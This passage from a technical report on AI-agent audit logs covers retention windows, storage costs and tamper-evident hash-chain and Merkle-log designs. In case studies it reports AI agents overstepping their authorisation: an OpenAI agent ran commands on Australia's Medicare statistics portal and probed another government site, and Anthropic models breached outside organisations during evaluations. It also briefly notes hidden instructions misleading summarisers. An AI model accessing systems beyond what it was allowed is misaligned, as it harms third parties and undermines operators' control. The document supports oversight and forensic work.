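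| Google (paid Gemini API) | 55 days | Longer where the law requires it |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can opt out of storage for abuse review |

Providers revise these terms, and individual contracts can differ, so the bank has to check the terms in force on the date of the decision. Providers keep these copies mainly to detect abuse, so a customer may not be able to get one for an audit, even within the window, unless the contract grants access.

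Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not store inputs and outputs after answering a request. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, since it leaves fewer copies of their customers' data. But it also reduces the provider's retention window to zero, so even an immediate investigation would have no provider's copy to compare with the bank's log. A bank that signs such a contract needs another independent record, such as the credit bureau's list of queries.

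The shortest-window rule assumes that all parties learn of the problem on the same day. Usually one party learns first and tells the others later, so each has its own delay. The full match fails if any party's delay exceeds its own window, and that party may not be the one with the shortest window. A vendor that keeps logs for 90 days but hears of the problem on day 100 has lost its entries, even if a provider that keeps logs for 30 days was warned on day 10 and saved its own.

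### Which questions suffer most

Some harms take a long time to appear. If an AI agent gives a customer bad advice about a pension, the loss may show up years later. The delay D then includes the time before there was anything to notice, and better monitoring of complaints won't shorten that time.

Appeals take a long time because a refused applicant may first complain to the bank, then go to an ombudsman and finally to court, and each body may ask for records that the previous one didn't need. If the bank places a legal hold on everything relevant when the first complaint arrives, only that complaint has to fall within the retention window. If it saves only the refusal letter and the final decision, the record of the agent's query to the credit bureau may have been deleted by the time the court asks for it two years later.

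When a small error repeats, the bank can usually find recent examples but not the early ones. Suppose a faulty tool makes the agent overcharge some customers by two euros a day, and somebody notices after 300 days. A 180-day log still holds enough errors for the bank to find and repair the fault. But the entries from the first 120 days have been deleted, so the bank can't work out from this log everyone it should repay. The deleted entries include the one that might have shown which software update caused the problem.

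Bias is even harder to check because it can't be seen in a single entry. Suppose the agent refuses 20% of applicants from one group and 24% from another with similar finances. An auditor would need about 1,680 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the bank handles 100 applications a month from each group, collecting that many takes 17 months. A six-month log holds only about 600 per group, which gives about a 40% chance of detecting the difference. The bank could keep monthly totals after deleting the entries, and these would be enough to show the gap. But the auditor would need the income and debts recorded in each application to find out whether they explain it.

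### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament make it possible to measure the delay for each party. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence, here in Australian Eastern time:

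| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent, which is researching medical spending, gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
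| 14 September | They begin to test whether the reported weakness is real | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm it | 88 |

Other reports date the access to 18 June because it was still that day in the United States. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the delay before notice at 84 days, counting from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. This discrepancy is harmless, but comparing two logs kept in different time zones can produce false mismatches in the same way.

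OpenAI took 54 days to detect the event, and the agency took 84. If both had kept logs for 60 days, OpenAI would have found its record six days before it expired, but the agency's record would have expired on 18 August, more than three weeks before the email. If the logs had been kept for 90 days, the agency would have had until 17 September to secure its record. These retention periods are hypothetical, and the long delay doesn't show that any log was missing.

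OpenAI's records did survive in enough detail for a fairly specific account. According to its email, the model used the public reporting interface to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said its review had found no sign that the model had opened patient records or credentials, deleted data or secured lasting access. It offered the agency supporting evidence.

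The finding about patient records is less well supported than the description of what the agent did. Zhao's argument about the unlogged third query implies that an absence of log entries supports the finding only if OpenAI's logs cover everything the agent sent to the portal. The agency could check that coverage against its own server logs, but an outsider could not. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on 25 September that neither side had released the agent's activity logs.

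Researchers had to work from public archives instead. A reconstruction on social media suggested that the agent had reached an entry point that required no login, and Martin's outlet confirmed this from copies of the portal's code in the Internet Archive. The outlet also found that the code directed visitors there, so the agent might have just followed the site's instructions. The files that the government said the agent had written to the server might have been chart images, which the portal produced automatically for every chart request. The archive preserved the portal's code, but not what the agent sent to it. OpenAI's email describes commands and a deliberate test file, which counts against the innocent explanation. The email is only one party's summary, but OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own agent's misconduct.

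Accounts of the agent's other visits also changed as more records became available. Australia's deputy prime minister said at first that contacts with three other government sites appeared entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of the three sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used a web-scanning service's public records to argue that agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the institute's site in May and June. According to Information Age's later timeline, the agent also tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. A record that an unrelated service happened to keep for three months helped correct the government's first impression.

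Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email. The government is also investigating why its systems failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If the agency would never have noticed the breach on its own, even a server log kept for ten years would have been useful only because OpenAI had kept records too.

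### Searches that reach back for months

OpenAI found the Medicare access because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to search old runs for similar behaviour. The delay between a run and its review depends on when the company decides to look, and one discovery can prompt inquiries into hundreds of older events at once. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review covers agent testing back to November 2025. By the October hearing, the oldest of those runs were about eleven months old. If OpenAI had deleted everything after 180 days, a search on the day of the hearing could have gone back only to early April, which would have included the Medicare run but none of the first five months of testing.

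Log entries that are within the retention window when a review begins can expire before anyone reaches them, unless the company suspends deletion for all the data under review from the first day. The risk is greater in a large search, which takes longer. OpenAI is using AI models and about 7,000 dedicated graphics processors to search some 50 petabytes of data, at more than $500,000 a day, and expects the work to take months.

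Organisational choices can also lengthen the delay. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, describe several episodes that OpenAI failed to notice for months and many that outside researchers found first. Reuters, where the three work, had earlier reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged investigators of the Hugging Face breach from looking into other incidents. OpenAI denies this. If the report is right, some records went unread in OpenAI's own systems while outside parties' retention windows were running out.

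After a similar search, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in runs going back to April. The earliest runs took place three to four months before the disclosure, so their records would have been lost from a 30-day log but not from a 180-day log. Enough of the record survived for Anthropic to identify the organisations and the models involved. In a separate search for breaches of Australian government systems, Anthropic reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This result provides little evidence about runs that Anthropic never recorded or whose records it had already deleted.

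In an older case, expired logs limited Microsoft's investigation of a stolen signing key. In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used the key to forge access credentials and read email at more than 20 organisations, including US government departments. Microsoft began investigating that June, after the US State Department noticed the intrusion and reported it. In September it said the key had most probably leaked through a crash report from April 2021, which the hackers could have reached through an engineer's compromised account. But because of its log retention policies, Microsoft had no logs with specific evidence that the hackers had taken the key this way. In March 2024 it added that it had not found a crash report containing the key.

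The mailbox intrusion was recent, and Microsoft could trace much of it. The suspected theft was up to 26 months old when it was investigated, and its explanation remained a hypothesis. Investigators often have to trace a recent event to an older cause, so the retention window has to cover both. After the incident, Microsoft raised the default retention of standard audit logs for business customers from 90 to 180 days. This helps customers check whether someone read their email in the past six months, but a 180-day window on Microsoft's own systems would still have fallen far short of the suspected theft in 2021.

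### Cockpit recorders

Aviation had the same problem with a much shorter window. For years, the cockpit voice recorders on most US airliners kept only the last two hours of sound and recorded over anything older. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four other airliners were waiting. The aircraft flew again before senior airline staff understood how serious the event had been, and the recorder replaced the audio of the incident. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The plane landed safely, but nobody switched off the recorder in time, and it recorded over the sound of the accident.

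Congress required 25-hour recorders in 2024. The US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended them in 2018, and Europe already required them on newly built large aircraft. The longer window suits the delays in these cases because an airline normally hears of a serious incident within a day. It would not help with a problem that takes a month to surface, but investigators have other records for that, such as maintenance files.

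When an audit log has a fixed size, its retention window depends on how fast the system writes to it. If a bank gives its AI agents one terabyte of log storage and overwrites the oldest entries when the space is full, a log that normally covers 180 days will cover only 60 when the agents write three times as much. A malfunctioning agent that repeats the same failed query thousands of times could overwrite the entries that show how the malfunction began. An operator that promises a window in days therefore has to monitor how fast its log fills up, or set the limit in days and let the storage grow.

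### The case for short windows

Many investigations start early, as OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did. OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring to its training runs, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. KBC reports that the monitoring enabled OpenAI to warn the government of New South Wales of a later breach within 48 hours. Anthropic told a hearing that it would notify the Australian authorities within days.

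The model partly supports this argument. If detection delays are exponentially distributed, the share of cases covered depends only on the ratio of the window to the mean delay, so halving the mean delay raises coverage as much as doubling the window. If monitors found every problem after three days on average, 30 days of logs would cover more than 99.9% of cases. Faster detection also limits ongoing harm, which a longer log can't do. A bank with a fixed budget might reasonably fund monitors before storage.

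Longer windows also bring diminishing returns. In the example with complaints, extending the window from 30 to 180 days adds 50 percentage points of coverage, and extending it from 180 to 730 days adds another 14. Each extra day of logs also holds personal data about thousands of people whose cases nobody will ever dispute.

But monitors mostly shorten the delay for problems that somebody thought to look for. An alarm for unexpected internet traffic would not go off if the agent ran a credit query under the wrong customer number, because the agent is supposed to query the bureau. For complaints, the bank can cut the delay more simply by listing in the refusal letter the records that the agent used, so that an applicant who sees a stranger's debts can object within days.

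Most companies probably seldom read their old logs, partly because reading them used to be expensive. No human team could have read the "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that OpenAI's review spans, and the company's own models now do most of that work. Few operators could pay $500,000 a day for such a review, but a bank's log is far smaller than 50 petabytes. As automated reading gets cheaper, a company that learns of a new kind of failure can search for earlier cases among decisions that nobody had questioned, as far back as its log entries go.

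## What does it cost to keep the full record?

A company that wants to search old decisions for a new kind of failure pays to write, index, store, protect and read its log. An index is a lookup structure that lets staff find a customer number without reading the whole log. For text, writing and indexing usually cost more than storage in the first years, and reading the full log costs far more than either.

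### An estimate for 30,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents around the clock, and each produces 50 tokens a second at 4 bytes a token. Together they produce 6 MB a second, or about 518 GB a day and 189 TB a year. The rates are assumptions, and the estimate counts each piece of text once and leaves out images.

Google Cloud charges $0.50 per gibibyte (GiB, about 7% more than a gigabyte) to write entries to a searchable log. This covers indexing and the first 30 days of storage. Each further month costs $0.01, and searches are free. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists ordinary file storage at about $0.02 per GiB a month and archive storage at about $0.0012, both without a search index. One year of text from the 30,000 agents is about 176,000 GiB, which at these 2026 list prices costs:

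| | Writing and indexing | Keeping each entry for 1 year | Keeping each entry for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable log | $88,000 | $19,000 | $210,000 |
| Standard storage | Small request fees | $42,000 | $423,000 |
| Archive storage | Small request fees | $2,500 | $25,000 |

With a one-year window, the searchable log costs about $107,000 a year, or less than $4 per agent. Writing entries to the log accounts for more than four fifths of that. At Google's prices, it takes 51 months for the charges for storing an entry to equal the charge for writing it.

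The balance between writing and storage costs differs on other price lists. *Amazon CloudWatch*, the price page for the logging service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives an example with 72 TB of logs from AWS's own services. Delivering them costs $13,414 and storing them costs $922 a month, so the total storage cost exceeds the delivery cost after about 15 months. Elastic, which sells search software, advertises prices from $0.07 per gigabyte written and $0.017 per gigabyte stored each month. At those rates, the total storage cost exceeds the writing cost after about four months.

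Protecting the logs costs extra. AWS charges $0.12 per gigabyte to scan logs for sensitive data and mask it, which would add about $21,000 a year. Google charges the full writing price again for a second searchable copy in a separate project. A compressed second copy in archive storage would cost much less and still let an auditor compare the two.

### Why real logs are larger

The largest increase comes from repetition. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent's software sends it the whole context every time. Suppose an agent makes 200 model calls and adds 2,000 tokens of context each time. The first call contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 400,000. A log that stores every call whole holds

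2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2,000 × 20,100 = 40.2 million tokens.

A log that stores only the additions holds 400,000 tokens, about a hundredth as many as one that stores the full text of every call. The full log of a run of n calls stores each token (n + 1)/2 times on average, so a run with twice as many calls stores about twice as many copies of each token.

At 50 tokens a second, this run takes a little over two hours. If all 30,000 agents work in runs like it and the log stores every call whole, the volume rises from 189 TB to 19 PB, and writing it to Google's searchable log costs $8.9 million a year instead of $88,000. But models have a maximum input length, so the software eventually shortens the context and the growth stops.

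Images add more than text. Each agent in the estimate produces about 17 MB of text a day. If it also operates a screen and saves a 500 KB screenshot every ten seconds, the screenshots add 4.3 GB a day, about 250 times as much. A continuous screen recording at one megabit a second adds 10.8 GB a day. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) puts full screenshots for a thousand steps at hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, compared with half a megabyte for the text records of the same steps. The paper also notes that nobody can retake a screenshot once the screen has changed, whereas software can often repeat a command or reopen a file.

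A scanned loan application that the agent retrieves might take up 5 MB, while the text that software extracts from it takes up 40 KB. The model read the extracted text, but only the scan can show whether the software misread a digit. If the agent looks up the same lending rules for every applicant, one stored copy of each version is enough.

### Ways to shrink a log

| Method | Saving | Effect on reconstruction | Effect on verification |
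|---|---|---|---|
| Storing only additions | About 100-fold in the example | None, if the log also records every cut and replacement | The checker has to rebuild an input before checking its hash |
| Removing duplicates | Depends on how much text entries share | None while the shared copy exists | None, if each entry keeps the hashes of its parts |
| Compression | 2.4-fold and 5-fold in AWS's examples | None | None, if the software hashes the text before compressing it |
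| Sampling | 10-fold if the operator keeps a tenth | Unsampled runs are lost | The log can't support claims about every action |
| Summaries | Often very large | Exact wording and omitted details are lost | The hash covers only the summary |
| Cheaper tiers | About 17-fold from standard to archive at Google | None, but investigators may wait hours | A full check means reading the archive back |

The bank can reconstruct what the model saw on every call without storing a complete copy of the input each time. Each entry can hold the new text, a note of anything the software removed or replaced, and a hash of the full input. An investigator rebuilds the input from the earlier entries and compares hashes. If the software dropped a message without recording it, the hashes won't match, though the mismatch can't restore the missing text. One lost entry also makes every later input in the run harder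 to rebuild. Storing a full copy at every twentieth call limits how many inputs a lost entry affects. In the example, this raises the total from 400,000 to about 2.6 million tokens, a fifteenth of the full log.

Removing duplicates also works across runs. The software stores each block of text once and refers to it by its hash. This complicates retention, because the software must keep a shared block until the last entry that uses it expires. Shah and Kathrotia describe a related problem with agents that save notes for later sessions. If a note from January influences a decision in September, the January messages behind it must be kept as long as the note, or investigators can't trace where it came from. The bank would have to keep those messages past their normal retention period or delete the note along with them.

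The common gzip compression format looks back only 32 KB for matching text, while the context in the example grows to 1.6 MB, so gzip can't match a long call with the copy in the call before it. Compressors that look back further can find the match. The order of hashing, compression and encryption also matters. If the hash covers the compressed file, changing the compression software later can change the hash even though the text is the same. Encryption has to come after compression, because encrypted data barely shrinks.

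Sampling works better for measuring rates than for investigating complaints. If the bank keeps a random tenth of its runs, there is only a one in ten chance that it kept the refused applicant's. Sampling also makes rates slower to measure. The bias test described earlier, which took 17 months with complete records, would take 14 years with a tenth of the runs. A better compromise is to keep the tool calls and hashes of every run and sample only the longer texts.

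Cheaper storage tiers keep the whole record but make it slower and more expensive to use. *AWS S3 Glacier Pricing in 2026* (Kanani, 2026) lists storage in AWS's cheapest archive class at $0.00099 per gigabyte a month. Restoring 10 TB takes 12 hours and costs $200, about as much as storing it for 20 months. According to AWS's price page, *Amazon S3*, this class has a minimum term of 180 days, so a company that deletes a log after 90 days still pays for the other 90. The page also lists a charge for 40 KB of metadata per archived object, so a company that archived every 512-byte entry separately would pay for about 80 times as much metadata as content. Rotation avoids this because the company can archive each closed segment as one large file.

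The choice of tier often decides how long an entry lasts. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a guide for companies that run agents, recommends different periods for different kinds of log:

| Kind of log | Recommended retention | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Debug | 7–14 days | Development |
| Operational | 30–90 days | Investigating incidents and recent trends |
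| Compliance | 1–7 years, depending on the rules that apply | Audits and legal discovery |

This saves money, but somebody has to sort the entries before knowing which ones an investigation will need. Complete model inputs are large and look like debugging data. If the bank classifies them as debugging data, it deletes them after two weeks at most, while it keeps the record of the refusal for years. With the detection delays assumed earlier for the bank, a 14-day log would still exist when the problem is detected in only about 17% of cases.

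### Why a summary cannot replace the record

A language model could reduce each run to a paragraph, which would take up almost no space. Suppose the paragraph for the January loan reads, "The agent checked the applicant's credit record and refused the loan because of high debts." It leaves out the customer number, the one detail that could show whether the agent looked up the wrong person. When the model wrote the paragraph, nothing indicated that the number would matter.

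Summaries already lose important information inside agents. When a context gets too long, many agents replace older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. In a benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, these summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set, such as an instruction not to touch certain files. Extracting the constraints separately before compaction preserved most of them. In another study they cite, agents merged their saved notes. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, the merged note kept a claim but lost the source's limits on how it could be used. These summaries were meant to help an agent continue its work, so a summariser built for auditors might do better.

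But even with a better summariser, nobody could check whether a summary was accurate once the original was gone. A hash would prove only that the summary hadn't changed since it was hashed. Strangers can also hide instructions in the web pages and emails the summariser has to read, so a text that misled the agent might mislead the summariser too.

Staff can still search a summary first to find the original entries they need. The log also has to contain any summary the agent worked from, because that summary was part of the model's input. The original messages should stay next to it so that an investigator can see what the summary left out.

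### What tamper evidence costs

Hashing and chaining entries adds little time or storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* measured a median of about 48 microseconds per entry for its full system, compared with 20 for plain text logging. Each entry took up 512 bytes, compared with 272. About one entry in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the software was closing a batch and signing its root. Most of the test data was synthetic. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a logging library for AI workflows, reports 22.42 microseconds per entry. This is 93 times as long as adding the same entry to an unprotected list in memory, but it still allows about 44,600 entries a second on one processor core. A single model call takes thousands of times longer than logging an entry.

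Shah and Kathrotia measured eight kinds of record, which had median production times of 12.5 to 82 microseconds and averaged 524 bytes. Most of a record consists of identifiers, hashes and labels, and the full text is stored separately. Their figures can be used to estimate the processing and storage that tamper evidence would require for the 30,000 agents. If every model call adds 2,000 tokens, each agent makes a call every 40 seconds. Suppose each call leaves three records, covering what the agent observed, the context it assembled and the action it took. The agents would then write about 194 million records a day, which would take about 55 minutes of processor time to produce and add 106 GB, a fifth of the volume of the text. The company could index only these records, for about $18,000 a year, and keep the text in ordinary storage.

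The small records are useful in an investigation. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 test runs and had a program trace each fault back to the step that caused it. The program found the right step in 98.3% of the runs when it had the full set of records, and in 16.7% when it had only a log of tool calls. Since the researchers designed both the records and the faults, real incidents would probably be harder to trace.

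Outside checkpoints can be expensive if the operator publishes them too often. *Agent Flight Recorder* puts a hash on a public blockchain after every 100 entries, so that people who share no trusted witness can still check the log. The paper estimates that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-fee network. At 194 million records a day, that is about $1.6 million a year, fifteen times the cost of the searchable log. Publishing one hash a minute for all the agents together would cost about $1,200 a year at the same price per publication, and would leave at most the last minute of records unprotected.

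### What companies discard

Many companies throw away most of their logs to save money, according to a 2026 survey by Dynatrace, which sells log management software. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* reports that the survey covered 450 senior IT leaders at large enterprises. Half of the organisations drop or never collect an average of 86% of their logs, even after filtering and combining entries. Two thirds of respondents said their log management costs more than it is worth. Spending on log tools averaged nearly $2.5 million a year per company, about half the budget for monitoring systems.

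Dynatrace benefits if readers conclude that they need a cheaper way to keep more logs. The 86% applies to only half of the companies and covers every kind of log. Much of what those companies drop may be routine messages that no investigator would miss, so the survey can't show how many audit logs of AI agents are lost.

Help Net Security also points out that the teams that set retention periods are usually responsible for spending, while a separate security team needs the logs after a breach. The teams that set the periods see the savings every month, but the security team may not discover for a year that logs it needs are gone. This would encourage deletion even if logs were fairly cheap to keep.

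At Google's rate, the survey's spending figure of $2.5 million would pay for indexing about 28 times the estimated yearly text of the 30,000 agents. A log that stores only additions would fit easily within that budget, but one that stores every call whole would cost more than three times the budget.

### Is storage the real constraint?

Storing text is too cheap to be the main obstacle. A million tokens take up 4 MB, which costs about 0.2 cents to write to Google's searchable log. If a model charges $1 to read a million tokens, one reading costs more than 500 times as much as writing and indexing the text. Reading the whole year's log at that price would cost about $47 million. People couldn't read it all, because keeping up with 30,000 agents would take roughly 270,000 people reading around the clock.

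OpenAI's review of its old agent runs also costs far more than storing them would. The review costs more than $500,000 a day, while archive storage for the same 50 PB would cost about $56,000 a month at Google's list price.

But few companies will ever read a whole log. The bank needs only the entries about one loan, and with a good index it can find them for almost nothing. High reading costs are a reason to index well and to choose carefully which runs a model should examine, but they are a weak reason to delete text, since storing unread text for years costs little.

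Storage becomes a serious constraint when agents work with screens. If all 30,000 agents saved a screenshot every ten seconds, they would produce about 47 PB a year, and keeping that in standard storage for a year would cost more than $10 million. The company would have to save fewer images, crop them or store only the parts that change between screenshots. It could save an image only when an agent clicks or submits something, but it would have no record of what was on the screen in between.

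Privacy and legal exposure remain even when storage is free. A compressed archive contains the same debts and addresses as the original log, and a court can order the bank to produce it from any storage tier. Storing only additions, removing duplicates and compressing save a lot of money without harming reconstruction, but they don't reduce the number of people whose data the bank holds. Sampling and early deletion reduce that number but also remove evidence.

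AWS recommends removing personal data before an entry reaches storage, because afterwards every person or program that reads the log becomes a data protection concern. This makes sense for passwords, which an investigator rarely needs. But if the bank's filter also removes customer numbers, the bank can no longer tell the applicant whose debts the agent looked up.

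## Can old parts of a log be removed without breaking its append-only guarantee?

A bank that logs customer numbers so it can answer complaints will eventually have to delete the entries that contain them. If an auditor later finds no entries for January, she needs to know whether the bank deleted them on schedule or an employee removed them to hide a mistake, but with ordinary log rotation she often can't tell.

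### How rotation can hide a deletion

Suppose the bank's software starts a new log file with its own hash chain every midnight. An employee can then delete the file for 14 January without breaking a link in any other file. The unlinked sessions in Sharif's draft can be deleted in the same way. The auditor may notice the missing date, but a day when the agent did not run would leave the same gap.

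A single chain that never restarts is still open to truncation, in which someone deletes its newest entries, as the employee did with e₄ and h₄. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a test that edited or deleted one event at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The plain hash chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last event, because no later entry contained that event's hash. The 90% detection rate reflects only the choice of ten positions and makes the gap look smaller than it is, because someone who has just misused the system will usually want to remove the newest entries. They can remove any number of these without detection, as long as no later entries remain.

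Grouping the events into Merkle trees closed the gap in the test because the root of each completed group also covered its last event. But the paper acknowledges that once an attacker controls the machine, only copies stored elsewhere can reveal that the end of the log is missing.

Some truncation is detectable as a side effect of how a program writes its log. Bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log*, the operator guide for a program that coordinates AI agents, warns against log tools that shorten a file while the program is writing to it. The program holds the last hash in memory, so its next entry would point to an entry that no longer exists. An attacker could presumably avoid this broken link by stopping the program first, because it would continue from the shortened file when restarted. The program re-verifies the last 100 entries at every start, but a truncated chain would pass that check.

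### Linked segments

The bank can stop whole files from vanishing unseen by linking each segment to the next. At the end of January, the software writes a closing entry:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entries | 3,100 (numbers 40,001 to 43,100) |
| Time range | 1 January, 00:02, to 31 January, 23:57 |
| Last hash | The hash of entry 43,100 |
| Signature | The bank's signature over the other fields |

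The February segment opens with the hash of this closing entry, and that hash also covers the last hash of January. In August, the bank deletes the 3,100 entries and keeps the closing entry. The auditor hashes the closing entry, finds the same hash at the start of the February segment, and continues checking from there. She also knows how many entries the bank deleted and which period they covered.

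If an employee deletes the whole February segment, March opens with a hash that matches nothing. If he deletes February's entries but leaves the closing entry to make the deletion look routine, the closing entry's time range shows whether they had expired. The bank can keep every closing entry forever, because they contain no customer data and take up little space. With daily segments and 500 bytes per closing entry, ten years of them take up less than 2 MB.

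*Agent Flight Recorder* links groups of log entries by computing Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), where Mₜ is the Merkle root of group t, so each linked hash depends on all earlier groups. The operator can delete a group's entries but keep the 32-byte Mₜ. A customer who saved an entry and its inclusion proof can still check the entry against Mₜ. With a plain hash chain, the customer would also need every later entry in the segment. AWS uses a similar chain of digest files for CloudTrail, its record of activity in customers' cloud accounts, but the customer has to trust AWS.

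Bernstein's program also carries the last hash over from one daily file to the next. By default it compresses files into an archive after 90 days, and anyone with both the live and archived files can verify the chain across them. A separate command computes a Merkle root over all the daily files, which exposes a deleted, inserted, reordered or edited file. The command normally won't produce a new root while the chain is broken, which prevents someone from accidentally covering up a change by recomputing the root. However, a scheduled deletion changes the set of files just as an unauthorized one would, so the operator needs a signed record of planned deletions to explain the difference.

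The link breaks when an operator of Bernstein's program changes the secret key. The program uses an HMAC, a hash that also depends on a secret key, so a new key starts a new chain from a row of zeros. According to the guide, the program has no way around this, and operators should verify the old chain, compute its Merkle root and archive everything before changing the key. But the new chain contains no sign that an old one existed. Writing the old chain's last hash into the new chain's first entry would fix this.

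The guide also suggests keeping the old key alongside the archive so that the old chain can still be verified. Checking an HMAC requires the same key as creating one, so anyone who obtains the key and the archive can rewrite the archive. With digital signatures, the auditor needs only a public key, which can't be used to forge entries. Signed closing entries are therefore better for records that must last for years.

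Linking segments does not protect the newest one, because no later segment refers to it yet. It also can't stop an operator from rewriting all the segments and signing new closing entries. Solving both problems requires a checkpoint outside the operator's control.

### Shards that close and retire

Certificate Transparency keeps its public logs from growing indefinitely by splitting them into shards. Each shard is a separate log with its own tree, and accepts only certificates whose expiry dates fall within a set period, such as a particular half-year. When the period is over, every certificate in the shard has expired, so browsers no longer need the shard.

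The operator first freezes the shard, so it accepts no more entries and its last checkpoint becomes final. Google's list of logs for the Chrome browser can record the final size and root of a frozen shard. Later the browser makers mark the shard as retired, and the operator can switch off its server. Anyone who wants to keep the entries has to copy them before the shutdown.

The operators of Rekor, the Sigstore project's public log of software signatures, split the log when a shard grows large. They stop new submissions, let the software add those already waiting, and then freeze the shard's tree. They record its length and public key and start a new tree. An entry's full identifier includes the number of its tree, so a user's software can query the correct shard.

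An outsider who saved a shard's final root can still check its entries after the server is gone. If she also saved a full copy of the entries, she can recompute the root and compare, but if she saved only one entry and its inclusion proof, she can check only that entry. Sigstore stores the inclusion proof and a checkpoint in the same file as the software signature, so a user can verify an old signature without contacting the log. The bank could likewise attach the relevant entries, their inclusion proofs and a witnessed checkpoint to each refusal letter. An applicant could then prove in October that those entries were in the January log, even if the bank had since deleted them.

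These shards are not linked by hashes, so detecting a missing shard depends on the list of shards. For website certificates, browser makers keep that list and many people watch it, but probably few would watch a bank's list of its own shards. If an employee deletes a shard and removes it from the list, the remaining shards still look complete unless a witness has a copy of the list or each shard begins with the hash of the previous shard's final checkpoint.

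An operator could also write to a shard that nobody knows about. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026) discusses this risk for a new kind of website certificate whose issuer keeps its own public log. If a fault leaves the issuer with two conflicting versions of a log, the issuer closes that log and continues in the next one. An issuer can number up to 65,535 logs, so a dishonest one might add entries to a high-numbered log that nobody is watching. The proposal therefore recommends accepting only a limited range of log numbers.

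Splitting a log by date makes the bank keep records longer than it intended. If it uses yearly shards and intends to keep entries for 180 days, it can't delete a shard until the entries from 31 December expire, so it keeps an entry from 1 January for 544 days. On average, entries stay for about twice the intended time. With monthly shards, none stays longer than 210 days.

Certificate Transparency mostly avoids this problem by sorting certificates into shards by expiry date. The bank could likewise choose a shard by the month an entry is due for deletion, so that records kept for twelve months would not delay the deletion of records kept for six. But one agent run might then leave entries in several shards, and an investigator would need time stamps or cross-references to put them back in order.

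### Pruning a Merkle log

Pruning works within a single log that continues to grow, so it needs no shards. Benjamin and colleagues specify how to do it in the July 2026 version of their proposal. An IETF working group has adopted the proposal, which gives it more standing than Sharif's individual draft, but it can still change. Their log has a minimum index, the number of the first entry that is still available. The operator prunes the log by raising this number, which makes earlier entries unavailable but leaves the tree's shape and root unchanged.

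Suppose another loan adds entries e₅ to e₈ to the four from January. The old four-entry root, K, is now the left half of a larger tree. After the January entries expire, the bank deletes them and all the hashes below K:

```
               root
             /      \
           K          m
     (entries 1–4)  /   \
        deleted    t     u
                  / \   / \
                 v   w x   y
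                 |   | |   |
                e₅  e₆ e₇  e₈
```

To check e₆, the auditor needs three hashes: v (the hash of e₅), u (the hash over e₇ and e₈) and K. She proceeds as follows:

1. Hash e₆ to get w.
2. Hash v and w together to get t.
3. Hash t and u together to get m.
4. Hash K and m together and compare the result with the root in the checkpoint.

The deletion does not change the three hashes in the proof, because a proof for e₆ never uses the individual entries on the left. The bank can also keep adding entries, since it can compute every new root from K and the entries after it.

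A single hash is enough here because four is a power of two. In general, the operator splits the deleted entries into complete subtrees, each as large as possible, and keeps one hash for each. If k entries are deleted, the number of hashes equals the number of ones in the binary form of k. Benjamin and colleagues show a log of 13 entries that has lost its first seven. Seven is 111 in binary, or 4 + 2 + 1, so the log keeps one hash for the first four entries, one for the next two and one for the seventh.

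For a cut after 1,000,000 entries, the sum is 524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64, so the operator has to keep seven hashes, or 224 bytes. The 30,000 agents from the storage estimate would produce about 71 billion small records a year, or 39 TB. To represent all of them, the operator would need at most 36 hashes, or 1,152 bytes.

The bank should compute these hashes, rebuild the current root from them and store several copies of them before it deletes anything. If it later loses one of the hashes, it can't derive the missing hash from the others. It could then no longer prove that new checkpoints extend the old ones, and would have to close the log and start another.

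This form of pruning can only delete entries from the beginning of the log. If a legal hold requires the bank to keep e₃, it can delete e₁ and e₂ but none of the later entries, even after they expire. A three-year lawsuit would force it to keep three years of other customers' records. The rule Benjamin and colleagues recommend has the same effect, because it lets an operator prune an entry only if all earlier entries have expired too.

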